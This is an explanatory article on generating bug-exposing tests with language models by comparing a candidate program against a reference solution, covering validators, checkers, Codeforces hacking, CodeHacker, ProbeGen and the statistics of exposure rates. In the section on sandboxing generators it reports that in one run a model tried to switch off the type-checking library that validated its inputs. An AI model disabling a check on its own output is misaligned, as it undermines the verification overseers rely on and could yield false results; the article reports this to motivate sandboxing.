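# Using a Reference Solution to Generate Bug-Exposing Tests with Language Models

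## The reference program, the candidate and the test that tells them apart

A bug-exposing test is an input that makes a faulty program misbehave, along with a way to detect the misbehavior. Programmers have long written such tests by hand or with random generators, and large language models can now write them too. One way to use a model for this starts with two programs. The first is the *reference program*, or gold solution, which people treat as correct and whose output is taken as the expected output. The second is the *candidate program*, which may contain bugs and may come from a student, a contestant or another model. The model has to propose a *distinguishing input*, on which the two programs behave differently. This must also be a *valid input*, meaning that it satisfies every constraint in the task statement, because the task doesn't define a correct answer for invalid inputs. A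 computer then runs both programs on the input and compares the results.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the leap-year rule as a running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Suppose a candidate program checks only for divisibility by 4. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is a leap year. A tester could run a sound test for each of those 199 years, and the faulty program would pass them all. It fails on 1900. If the task allows years from 1 to 10,000, only 75 of them are distinguishing inputs, and a tester who picks years at random needs 93 picks for a better than even chance of hitting one. Contest problems often take a graph or a list of 100,000 numbers as input, and there the failing cases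 can be far rarer.

Real test suites have gaps of this kind. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) re-examined 20,375 programs that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted, and reported the results in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*. Using tests from one coding agent (a language model that can run programs and edit files), they confirmed 589 *accepted-but-wrong programs*, which passed the official tests but fail on some valid input. Combining tests from five agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4% of the programs. This is a lower bound, because a program that passed all five agents' tests may still be wrong.

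In other studies, the rate varies with the test suite and the programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reported a lower rate. The programming site LeetCode rejected only 4 of 216 model-written repairs that had passed the benchmark's own tests. LeetCode's tests are finite too, so more of the repairs may be wrong. At the high end, *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) found that about 18% of the model-written programs that passed one benchmark's tests behaved differently from its reference program on some input. A difference is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug, though Allamanis and Yin tried to filter out unimportant differences.

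Benchmarks, model training and the grading of people's programs all depend on these verdicts. A coding benchmark score is usually the share of tasks on which a model's program passes the tests, so every wrong program that passes inflates it. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for outputs that pass a check. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one, and training then strengthens whatever produced it. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) therefore treats generating extra tests as a necessary part of training. Contestants and students also keep marks for programs that pass the tests but do not work.

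### Who decides what the right output is?

Producing more test inputs is easier than knowing the right output for each. The part of a test that decides whether an output is correct is called the *test oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle. A crash is never the right answer, so a test can reject it without any special knowledge. Judging most outputs, though, requires already having the right answer, and no person is likely to work that out by hand for a large random input.

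A reference program removes much of the difficulty, because the tester can run it to get the expected output. An ordinary unit test contains an input and an expected output, and a model can get the output wrong even when the input is excellent. With a reference program, the model only has to supply the input. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly adopts this division of work to keep a model's invented answers out of the verdict.

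How much to trust the result then depends on the reference program. Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by their source of authority, which is what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. Their seven sources include a separate implementation, a written specification, a person's criteria and the model's own knowledge. They rank reference implementations by independence, with a separately developed program first and agreement among several programs from the same model last, because those programs may share a mistake. This ranking is a conceptual argument, and the review does not measure error rates.

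Barr and colleagues judge an oracle against a hypothetical "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right by that standard, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. Exact comparison with a correct reference program is sound, but it is not complete when a task has several right outputs, such as a list that can be in any order. Testers then need a *checker*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that a single ground truth may not exist, because software engineering is partly a social process and engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. This matters little for the leap-year rule but much more for a large application whose users rely on undocumented behaviour.

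### Compilers, contests and repairs

Comparing two programs to find bugs is a much older idea than language models. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the method, based on work on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. The tester feeds the same generated test to several comparable programs, and if one gives a different result, the test may expose a bug. The main complication McKeeman saw is that two different results can both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. McKeeman also graded the quality of inputs on seven levels, from random characters to programs built around a realistic model. Inputs at the lowest level rarely got past the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits text into words.

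Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, took the method much further with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. When two compilers disagree on a program with only one legal meaning, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more a majority vote suggests which. Most of the engineering went into ensuring that each program had only one legal meaning. To be a valid input, a program must never trigger any of the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard or depend on any of its 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour.

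No compiler in such a vote is assumed to be correct, but programming contests do have a program that is. On the contest site Codeforces, a participant can "hack" a rival's accepted program by submitting an input on which it should fail. As the user qwexd explains in a guide to hacking, the site rejects inputs that break the task's constraints (a program that makes this check is a *validator*) and then compares the rival's output with the answer from the jury's own solution. The Codeforces contest rules award 100 points for a successful hack and deduct 50 for a failed one. The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, announced an "uphacking" phase in which top-division participants can keep attacking solutions for a week after almost any contest, and each input that works is added to the problem's permanent tests. When commenters asked what would happen if the jury's solution were wrong, the answer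 was that the site assumes it is right.

Hort and Moonen built the *Codehacks* dataset from records of these hacking attempts. Of 1,002,339 attempts, 393,382 succeeded, or 39% (the paper reports 42.1%, which doesn't match its own counts). Most successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and a smaller group made it exceed its time limit. Human attackers often misjudged the constraints too, and 15.4% of all attempts used invalid inputs. Codeforces abbreviates long inputs in its records, so Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 successful hacks, which left 288,617 for 5,578 problems. They could match these to the source code of only 2,196 broken programs.

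The third line of work comes from automated program repair, where a system changes faulty code until it passes the tests. Researchers soon found that many of these patches were wrong, and began to use the human developer's fix as a reference program. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. One early tool, DiffTGen, looked for inputs on which a patch and the human fix behave differently, and found bug-exposing tests for 39 of 79 suspect patches. A later procedure called RGT, for "random testing with ground truth", did the same for 638 patches and caught 274 of the 381 that earlier researchers had labelled wrong.

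### Three arrangements

*Solution attack* is a convenient but unsettled name for the procedure in which a model compares a reference program with a candidate and proposes inputs that might distinguish them, which are then checked by execution. Shi and colleagues call it hacking, and one of the agents in *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, is called Hacker. Allamanis and Yin present their method as a form of differential testing. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls the task counterexample creation. These terms are useful for searching the literature.

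The same words can cover quite different set-ups, and what separates them is which program's code the model gets to read.

| Arrangement | Candidate program | Reference program | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The model reads it | The model does not see it; it only checks the result | Shi and colleagues; main runs of Sinha and colleagues |
| (b) Solution attack proper | The model reads it | The model reads it | Allamanis and Yin; one variant in Sinha and colleagues |
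| (c) | The model does not see it | The model reads it | Xie and colleagues |

Under (a), the model has to work out the correct behaviour from the task statement and then find where the candidate departs from it. The reference program may be needed only during training. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses it to verify the model's tests at that stage, and the trained model then works from the statement and the candidate alone.

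Under (b), the model is given the correct behaviour as code. It can look for where the two programs diverge, and in Allamanis and Yin's system it also gets the outputs of both programs on its earlier attempts. This makes the search better informed, but it also means the model may target a difference that is irrelevant to the task.

In arrangement (c), the model has to anticipate mistakes in programs it has never read. This is probably a disadvantage for any single candidate, but one suite works for any number of candidates, which saves money. Xie and colleagues cite a cost analysis from the UOJ-Bench benchmark, in which attacking submissions one at a time costs $100,000 a year.

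### Three measures

Three metrics measure how well tests separate correct programs from wrong ones. The *exposure rate* is the share of wrong candidates for which a distinguishing input is found. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct candidates that the generated tests reject. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged candidates that are wrong.

The RGT experiment shows all three at work. Besides the 274 patches it caught among those labelled wrong, RGT flagged 16 of the 257 labelled correct. On inspection ten of the 16 turned out to be wrong after all, and six were false alarms. Moving those ten to the other row, and taking every other label as it stands, gives this table:

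| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 284 | 107 | 391 |
| Correct patches | 6 | 241 | 247 |

The exposure rate is 284 out of 391, or 73%. The false rejection rate is 6 out of 247, or 2.4%. Flag precision is 284 out of 290, or 98%. As Wu and colleagues point out, DiffTGen's 39 out of 79 is not an exposure rate, because nobody had established that all 79 patches were wrong.

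Any one of these numbers can be perfect while the tests are worthless. A test that every program fails has an exposure rate of 100%. To address this, *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for test suites written by coding agents, counts the bugs caught only after discarding any test that the reference program fails. It also reports the share of tests that are valid. An empty suite never rejects a correct program. A tester who flagged only one of the 391 wrong patches, and no correct ones, would have a flag precision of 100% but miss the other 390.

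Exposure rate and false rejection rate therefore have to be considered together. Flag precision adds information because it also depends on the share of candidates that were wrong to begin with, which was 61% in the RGT set. Suppose tests with the same two rates were run on 1,000 accepted contest programs of which 30 were wrong, close to the share that Xie and colleagues confirmed with a single agent. The tests would flag about 22 of the wrong programs and about 24 of the 970 correct ones. Flag precision would fall from 98% to 48%, and a contest organiser who disqualified every flagged program would disqualify more correct programs than wrong ones.

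## How the attack runs and how execution checks it

A solution attack is a loop in which the model proposes an input, a few programs check it, and their results go back to the model if the attempt fails. One small task can illustrate every step.

The task gives a list of 1 to 100,000 integers, each between -1,000 and 1,000, and asks for the largest sum of a non-empty run, meaning one or more neighbouring numbers. For [4, -2, 5] the answer is 7, the sum of the whole list. Here are a reference program and a candidate program in Python:

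```python
def reference(nums):
    best = current = nums[0]
    for x in nums[1:]:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best

def candidate(nums):
    best = current = 0
    for x in nums:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The reference starts its best sum at the first number, while the candidate starts it at 0, so it never returns a negative answer. On [-3, -1, -2], the reference returns -1 and the candidate returns 0. The two programs disagree exactly when every number in the list is negative.

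Random testing finds all-negative lists slowly. If a tester draws values uniformly from -10 to 10, each number is negative with probability 10/21, so a random list of length 5 exposes the bug with probability (10/21)^5, about 2.4%. At length 20 the probability is about 4 in 10 million, and the tester would need nearly two million lists for an even chance of exposing the bug. Drawing the length at random from 1 to 20 raises the probability to 4.5%, because very short lists are often all negative, but the tester has to think of doing that. Someone reading the code finds the input at once from the two starting values.

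### From the prompt to a proposed input

In arrangement (b), the model receives the task statement and both programs and has to produce a distinguishing input. It needs the statement as well as the reference because code often leaves out the constraints. For example, neither function above contains the limit of 100,000 numbers.

Some prompts include more information. *Mokav* (2024) describes an early system that starts from a test on which both programs agree, and gives the model that test's output and data recorded during the run. The system found a distinguishing input for 1,255 of 1,535 program pairs (81.7%) in one benchmark. The prompt in *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) contains the reference, the current test generator, and a set of "near-miss" candidates that pass many simple tests. The model must rewrite the generator so that more near misses fail while the reference still passes.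 The generator may not refer to any particular near miss, so that its tests remain usable against other programs.

The model can answer with the input itself, such as [-3, -1, -2]. This is impractical for a list of 100,000 numbers, so many systems ask for a *generator*, a short program that prints the input. One line of Python can print 100,000 copies of -1. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a deterministic generator, which prints the same input every time. Shi and colleagues also use random generators seeded from the clock. A tester must save the input these generators print to be able to reproduce a failure.

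Nobody has reviewed the generator's code, so it should run in a sandbox where it can't interfere with the checks. In one run by Allamanis and Yin, the model tried to switch off the library that checked the types of its inputs. The attempt failed, but a successful one could have produced false counterexamples.

### The validator

Suppose the model proposes the empty list. The reference would crash because there is no first number, and the candidate would return 0. This difference would not show a bug in the candidate, because valid inputs contain at least one number. So the validator rejects the input before either program runs. For this task, it checks that the length is between 1 and 100,000, reads exactly that many integers, checks that each is within range, and confirms that nothing follows them.

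Codeforces requires a validator for every problem. Problem setters can write one with testlib, a library by MikeMirzayanov whose functions read a value and check its range in one step. A testlib validator also checks the format strictly and rejects a file for a single extra space. Range checks are easy to write, but some problems also require a graph to be connected or have no cycles, and the validator then needs a separate algorithm to check that.

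Invalid tests are common enough to distort results. When Shi and colleagues applied their validators to CodeContests, a widely used dataset of contest problems, only 71% of its tests were valid. In their audit, Xie and colleagues confirmed that 906 accepted submissions were wrong, but dropped another 1,094 because every input that seemed to break them was invalid. Some of the dropped submissions may well contain bugs, but the invalid inputs are not evidence of them.

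A validator can be too strict or too loose, and Shi and colleagues give an example of each from the later CodeContests+ dataset. In one problem, certain values could be as low as 0, but the validator required at least 1, so it would have rejected any distinguishing input in which one of those values was 0. In another, the statement allowed 100,000 pairs of friends, but the validator allowed about two million. A correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time on an input that exceeded it and look faulty. For someone who wants to avoid false accusations, a loose validator is worse, because a strict one only causes real bugs to be missed.

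Xie and colleagues took several precautions against loose validators. A model wrote each validator from the task statement alone, without seeing the inputs to be checked. They used a validator only if it accepted every official test and rejected an empty file. They also had a model from a different family write 416 invalid inputs, some with broken formatting and others with subtler faults, such as a cycle in a graph that should be a tree. The validators accepted none of them.

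### Running the programs and comparing their outputs

The reference runs first, under the task's time and memory limits. If it crashes or runs out of time, there is no expected output to compare with the candidate's, so the input is useless. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) is stricter and requires several accepted human-written programs to give the same output. If the outputs differ, or if a program exceeds a limit, the model receives the error and revises its generator.

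The candidate runs next, and a crash counts as a failure without any comparison of outputs. But a correct program with deep recursion may crash only because the tester gave it less stack memory than the contest did. Xie and colleagues removed the default stack limit for this reason, and Shi and colleagues copied the Windows compilers and settings that Codeforces uses, including a 256-megabyte stack.

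Timeouts are harder to interpret. A second candidate that tries every run would compute the right sum, but a list of 100,000 numbers has about 5 billion runs, so the program would be far too slow. Shi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues count a timeout as a failure, as in a programming contest. Xie and colleagues allow an extra half second and still exclude timeouts from all their bug counts, because whether a slow program is wrong depends on what the problem's author intended. Both policies are reasonable, but exposure rates under them are not directly comparable.

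If both programs finish, the checker decides whether the candidate's output is acceptable. It takes the input, the participant's output and the jury's answer, and returns a verdict, following the convention in a guide by the Codeforces user Zlobober. The largest-sum task has one right output for each input, so plain comparison is enough. If the task also asked where the run is, [2, -2, 2] would have three right answers: the first number, the last number and the whole list. The checker would then have to add up the run the candidate reported and compare its total with the reference's.

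Deng and colleagues needed custom checkers for six of the 39 problems they took from the USA Computing Olympiad. One checker replays the swaps a candidate reports, checks that there are not too many, and compares the final string with the target. For the other 33, a standard comparison of the two outputs was enough.

Decimal outputs should be compared with a tolerance. Most languages compute 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, and a correct program that adds numbers in a different order may get a slightly different result. Xie and colleagues first compared outputs exactly and later removed 24 false flags caused by rounding. If the task statement gives a tolerance, the comparison should use it, because a loose tolerance can hide a real error.

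### Repeated runs, feedback and another attempt

A program that uses random numbers, several threads or uninitialised memory can give different outputs on the same input. Xie and colleagues therefore run each failing candidate three more times and keep the flag only if it gives the same wrong output, or crashes, every time. This misses some real bugs, because reading uninitialised memory is a fault even when the output is often right.

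In the audit of one agent's results, repeated runs removed 7 of the 736 flagged programs and the rounding tolerance removed 15. Another 125 were removed because a vote among a larger group of accepted programs contradicted the expected output, leaving 589. Errors in the expected output were therefore a much bigger problem in this sample than unstable programs.

When an attempt fails, the model gets the reason and tries again. The whole loop looks like this:

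```text
attack(statement, reference, candidate, validator, checker, max_attempts):
    history = empty list
    repeat up to max_attempts times:
        proposal = model(statement, reference, candidate, history)
        x = the literal input, or the output of the generator in a sandbox
        if there is no x:
            add the generator's error to history; try again
        if validator(x) rejects:
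            add the broken constraint to history; try again

        expected = run(reference, x, limits)
        if the reference crashed or exceeded a limit:
            add the error to history; try again

        for each of 4 runs:
            output = run(candidate, x, limits)
            verdict = CRASH, TIMEOUT or MEMORY if the run failed,
                      otherwise checker(x, output, expected)

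        if every run gave the same failure:
            return x, expected, output, verdict
        add x and the results to history
    return "no distinguishing input found"
```

An attack on the largest-sum candidate might go as follows.

| Proposed input | Validator | Reference | Candidate | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, -2, 5] | Accepts | 7 | 7 | The model gets both outputs and tries again |
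| [] | Rejects | Not run | Not run | The model learns that the list needs at least one number |
| [-3, -1, -2] | Accepts | -1 | 0 | Three more runs agree, and the loop returns the input |

If the loop runs out of attempts, the candidate may still be wrong. The tool PatchDiff adapts the idea to software repositories, where the model must write a whole test instead of an input.

A model attacks much better when it can run code. Deng and colleagues tested one 35-billion-parameter model in arrangement (a). When it had to answer straight away, it broke 16% of the wrong programs. With a sandbox to try out its own tests, it broke 41%, even though it never learned whether its final input had worked.

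### ProbeGen

ProbeGen, Allamanis and Yin's system for disproving that two programs are equivalent, uses arrangement (b). The programs are Python functions. On each turn, the model writes a generator that yields one or more sets of arguments, and the typeguard library checks these arguments against the function's declared types. Both functions then run, and if their results match, the model gets the results and writes another generator.

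ProbeGen treats two decimal numbers as matching if they are very close, and two "not a number" values as matching each other. Any two errors match, whatever their type or message. ProbeGen compares only the first 1,000 items in a result, so it would miss a later difference. It also requires deterministic functions and may miss side effects, such as a change to a file.

The type check is a weak validator. An empty list is still a list, so it would pass in the largest-sum example, and ProbeGen would record a difference between an error and 0. A second model call is then supposed to filter out such cases. It receives the task statement, the input and the two outputs, and classifies the difference as important or irrelevant. It should discard a difference if the input breaks a condition that the task implies, for example by giving a negative number of students, or if the outputs differ only in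 something the task leaves open, such as the order of a list.

One published run shows why inputs with a poor rationale are still worth testing. The task is to decide whether a character can cross a grid with holes by following a list of directions, taking at least one step in each. The candidate wrongly allows zero steps because its loops start from the current cell. The model missed this bug. It first wrote that the differences between the programs did not matter, then misread the results of its first attempt, and then guessed that the search order was to blame. But the grid it built to test that guess had a hole where the compulsory step led. The reference returned False and the candidate returned True, so execution confirmed the input even though the model's explanation was wrong.

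ProbeGen can also sample several different continuations at each turn, which turns the search into a tree. Allamanis and Yin wanted to know whether to spend a budget on more samples or more turns. They ran large trees, with up to five samples at each of five levels, and computed how often a cheaper search would have succeeded. The probability of success σ at a point in the tree is 1 if that input distinguishes the programs. Otherwise it is the average, over all ways of choosing k of the sampled continuations, of

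1 - (1 - σ₁)(1 - σ₂)...(1 - σₖ).

Suppose only one of five continuations succeeds. A search that samples two of them will include it in 4 of the 10 possible pairs, so σ is 40%. By this measure, adding turns generally helped more than adding samples, though some sampling kept the model from getting stuck on one idea. A search that sampled widely at first and less at each later turn reached a 90% chance of success with about a quarter of the compute of a full tree. The main experiment used three continuations on the first turn, two on the second, and one on each of the third and fourth, which takes at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 model calls.

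The main experiment used about 10,000 programs that models had written for LBPP, a Python benchmark with a reference and unit tests for each task. ProbeGen could run 89% of them, which divide as follows:

| | ProbeGen found a difference | ProbeGen found none |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the unit tests | 10.8% | 33.6% |
| Failed the unit tests | 49.7% | 5.9% |

ProbeGen found a difference for 89% of the programs that failed the unit tests (49.7 out of 55.6) and 24.3% of those that passed (10.8 out of 44.4). Two people examined a sample from the programs that passed and judged 77.1% of the differences to be important, which reduces the estimate to 18.7%. The figure of about 18% for this benchmark comes from that estimate. It doesn't describe ordinary model output, because Allamanis and Yin wanted a wide variety of mistakes and told the models to answer as, for example, a "careless" or "incompetent"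 programmer.

Without the filter, ProbeGen would have flagged 43% of the programs that passed the tests. But the filter also lowers the share of test-failing programs that ProbeGen flags from 94% to 89%. Some cases have no clear answer. One task asks for the number of times a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. ProbeGen found that, in the Greek text ΣΣΣΣ, the reference counts ΣΣ three times and the candidate counts it once. The counts differ because the Greek letter sigma has a different lower-case form at the end of a word, and the programs convert the text to lower case at different stages. Allamanis and Yin describe this case as contentious and suggest that it might be irrelevant in a student exercise but significant in software for users in many countries.

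They also compared ProbeGen with Hypothesis, a random testing library, which had three minutes of processor time per program. Hypothesis could run only 60% of the programs. It flagged 72% of those that passed the unit tests, but many flags were spurious because it had only the input types, not the task's other conditions. Reading the code helps a search find rare differences, but a good validator is still needed.

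### CodeHacker

CodeHacker, by Shi and colleagues, puts much more effort into the validator and checker. It uses arrangement (a), so for the largest-sum candidate the model would have to infer from the word "non-empty" that the answer can be negative. A candidate's failure counts only if the reference passes on the proposed input.

CodeHacker attacks its own validator and checker before it attacks any candidate. A model writes the validator, then looks for an invalid input that it accepts and a valid one that it rejects. If either attack works, the model gets the input that the validator handled wrongly and rewrites the validator. The attacks continue until a set number in a row have failed. The checker goes through the same process, with wrong outputs that it might accept and unusual correct outputs that it might reject. One original checker, for a task about dividing a phone number into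 groups, deleted all spaces before examining the output, so it accepted answers with spaces that the task did not allow.

The model could "correct" a good checker based on an answer that is itself wrong. To reduce this risk, CodeHacker limits these attacks to very small inputs, has the model derive the right output step by step, and has a second model review the result. People still had to write or repair the tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems. For example, a checker may have to decide whether two graphs have the same structure, which can be as hard as the original task.

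The attack starts with a model acting as a code analyst. It can run the candidate on small inputs to test a hypothesis, and it can run Python to work out, for example, whether a value will overflow. Three kinds of generator then produce the test inputs.

The first does *stress testing* with random inputs, mostly close to the maximum size. This can break programs whose logic has no obvious weak point. One candidate program had to find the largest set of numbers from 1 to n whose factorials multiply to a perfect square. It used the remainder when n is divided by 4 to guess which numbers to leave out, and stress testing showed that it fails at n = 998,787.

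The second generator writes logic-specific inputs based on the analyst's report. In another task, the program has to write a number N as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. The candidate always printed 6, 10, 14 and N - 30. CodeHacker found that the last number could repeat one of the others and proposed 36, 40 and 44, the three values of N where this happens.

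The third generator makes *anti-hash* inputs. Some programs compare long strings by their hashes, which are much shorter numbers. A common method gives each letter a number a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and computes

(a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + ...) mod p

for a fixed base q and modulus p. Equal strings always have equal hashes, but different strings sometimes do too, and then the program treats them as the same. An attacker can read q and p in the source code. The task is then to find small differences between letters, not all zero, that make the same sum divisible by p. CodeHacker does this with lattice reduction, a mathematical technique for finding short vectors. For a smaller modulus it can simply generate random strings until two hashes coincide. About 1.18√p strings give an even chance of this, or roughly 75,000 when p is 4 billion. Only about 0.4% of the submissions were open to this attack, but it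 broke every one of them.

Shi and colleagues tested CodeHacker on submissions that had passed a dataset's tests but failed the official ones, so every submission was known to be wrong. The exposure rate depended heavily on the model, especially on whether it could reason at length before answering.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | Not reported |
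| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

Newer models do well with a much simpler setup. Deng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before a person found a test that made them fail. With a single answer and no tools, the model found such a test for 67% of them. The two sets of results come from different programs, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly.

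No single part of CodeHacker accounts for most of its success. With GPT-5-Mini, the exposure rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6% without the feedback loop, to 49.9% without the code analyst, and to 50.1% without stress testing. The choice of model affected the rate far more than any of these components.

Shi and colleagues also added the successful inputs to the existing tests for 2,000 problems from CodeContests+. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 86% to 96% on problems with one right output, and from 84% to 96% on problems that need a checker. The added inputs came from attacks on wrong programs that the old tests had missed, so the gain may be smaller on new programs. The share of officially accepted programs that the tests rejected rose slightly, from 4.0% to 4.1% and from 3.4% to 3.6% respectively. Shi and colleagues attribute this increase to wrong programs that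 had been officially accepted, but the official verdicts can't be used to rule out false rejections. Expert programmers inspected 600 of the new inputs and found that all were valid and broke the programs they targeted.

When Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs from the tests for problems that need a checker, the share of wrong programs rejected fell slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%. This happened because some wrong programs had been failing only on the invalid inputs.

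## What a difference proves, and what finding none proves

If a reference program and a candidate give different outputs on one input, they are not equivalent, however many other inputs they agree on. That alone doesn't make the candidate wrong. To conclude that it is wrong, a tester needs three premises:

1. The input is valid.
2. The reference program's output is right on that input.
3. The task allows no other output on that input.

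If all three premises hold, the candidate has failed to give the only right answer. The second premise concerns a single input, so the verdict can be sound even if the reference program has bugs on other inputs.

Sinha and colleagues' benchmark of wrong contest submissions relies on these three conditions. They use a validator for the first and the problem author's published solution for the second. To meet the third, they removed 152 of 647 problems because those problems allowed several outputs or required the program to interact with a grader.

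### Removing one premise at a time

Allamanis and Yin give the example of a function that checks whether a number is prime. Given -7, one version might raise an error and another might return False. If the task covers only positive numbers, it defines no right answer for -7, so the difference is not evidence against either version.

Swapping the two programs in the largest-sum task shows what happens without the second premise. The program that starts its best sum at 0 is now the reference. The input [-3, -1, -2] is still valid and still has one right answer, -1, but the tester records 0 as the expected output and rejects a correct candidate.

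*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives a real pair of contest programs that could cause the same mistake. Both check whether every marked cell in a grid has a marked neighbour. One moves any position outside the grid back to the nearest edge, so a marked cell in the corner counts as its own neighbour. On a grid whose only mark is in the corner, this program prints Yes and the other correctly prints No. A tester who used the faulty program as the reference would reject the correct one.

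The third premise fails, for example, when a task asks for the positions of certain items in a list but doesn't specify the order of the output. The reference returns [3, 4], the candidate returns [4, 3], and both are right. A checker makes this premise unnecessary, but large software projects rarely have one. Kachroo and colleagues warn that a patch can behave differently from the developers' own fix and still resolve the issue.

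### When the search finds nothing

A claim that two programs are equivalent covers every valid input, but an attack tries only a few. Even for the small largest-sum task, the number of valid inputs has about 330,000 digits.

A cleverer method can't always replace the search, because program equivalence is *undecidable*, which means no algorithm can take any two programs and always decide correctly whether they are equivalent. To see why, suppose we have any program P and write two others. Program A takes a whole number n and always prints 0. Program B takes n, runs P for n steps, then prints 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. A and B agree on every n exactly when P never finishes. So an algorithm that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

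The same example shows that testing can prove two programs different but can't prove them equivalent. A tester can try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If P finishes, a difference eventually appears. If P never finishes, the outputs always match, but the tester can never rule out a difference at some larger n. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to most contest tasks, which have a finite number of valid inputs and a time limit, but there are still far too many inputs to try them all. People and models can prove that particular pairs of programs are equivalent, but not by running more tests.

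Kachroo and colleagues relied on this asymmetry when they audited program pairs that a benchmark had labelled equivalent or inequivalent. If they ran an "equivalent" pair and saw a difference, they counted the label as wrong. If their system judged an "inequivalent" pair equivalent and they could not find a difference, they kept the label and counted the case as their system's error.

A search can also find nothing because the two programs share a bug. If both largest-sum programs started at 0, they would return the same wrong answer on every all-negative list, and the search would never expose the bug. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently often failed on the same inputs, because the programmers had read ambiguous specifications in the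 same way and chosen similar designs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits the experiment with programs written by coding agents, which may also share bugs. The risk is probably greatest when the same model wrote both the reference and the candidate.

ProbeGen's results give some idea of how often a search misses bugs. About 15% of the programs for which it reported no difference failed the benchmark's own unit tests, according to the published table (the paper's text gives 12.5%). The true share of wrong programs is probably higher, because the unit tests miss bugs too. But Allamanis and Yin chose prompts that would produce a wide variety of mistakes, so the share is probably lower in most other collections of programs.

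### Repeated attempts

An obvious response to a failed search is to try again. Suppose each attempt has probability p of exposing a particular bug, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts miss the bug with probability (1 - p)^n, so the chance of exposing it is

1 - (1 - p)^n.

With p = 0.1, 20 attempts expose the bug 88% of the time. A tester who exposes 10% of wrong programs with one attempt each might therefore expect to expose 88% of them with 20. This is right only if every bug has the same p. Suppose instead that half the bugs have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, perhaps because the reference shares them or because the model never thinks of the kind of input that triggers them. One attempt still exposes 10% of the bugs on average, so the tester's first measurement can't distinguish the two cases. Further attempts can:

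| Attempts | Exposed if every bug has p = 0.1 | Exposed if half have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but whenever p varies between bugs, putting the average p into the formula overestimates what repeated attempts will find.

A tester can detect the problem by tracking how many new bugs each attempt exposes. If every bug has p = 0.1, each attempt exposes 10% of the remaining bugs. In the mixed case, the 21st attempt exposes only 0.2% of them, because nearly all the remaining bugs have p = 0.

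The value of p depends on the search method as well as the bug. Sinha and colleagues found 21 submissions with planted code that gives a wrong output only when the input contains one unlikely number. A random test would almost never contain that number, but a person reading the code can spot it easily. When new attempts stop finding anything, a different model or a random generator may help more than further attempts of the same kind. In Xie and colleagues' audit, adding four agents raised the number of confirmed wrong programs by more than half.

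The attempts are also probably not independent, since one model given the same prompt tends to repeat the same ideas. Feedback from earlier attempts can help the model try different ideas, but it also makes later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the simple formula no longer applies.

How much a failed search should reassure us about a single candidate depends on these assumptions. Suppose the candidate has a 10% chance of being wrong before the search, and the attack never flags a correct program. After 20 failed attempts, that chance falls to 1.3% if every bug has p = 0.1, but only to 5.3% in the mixed case.

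### Base rates

In practice an attack sometimes flags correct programs, so flag precision depends on the base rate (the share of candidates that are wrong), as the RGT figures showed. The illustrative figures below assume that the attack exposes 60% of wrong candidates and that faults in the reference programs cause it to flag 5% of correct ones.

| | 100 of 1,000 candidates are wrong | 500 of 1,000 candidates are wrong |
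|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Correct candidates flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Flag precision | 57% | 92% |
| Candidates not flagged | 895 | 675 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 4.5% | 30% |

Judged by the candidates it flags, the same attack looks unreliable on the first set and very good on the second. The order is reversed for unflagged candidates. Few of them are wrong in the first set, mainly because few candidates in that set were wrong to begin with.

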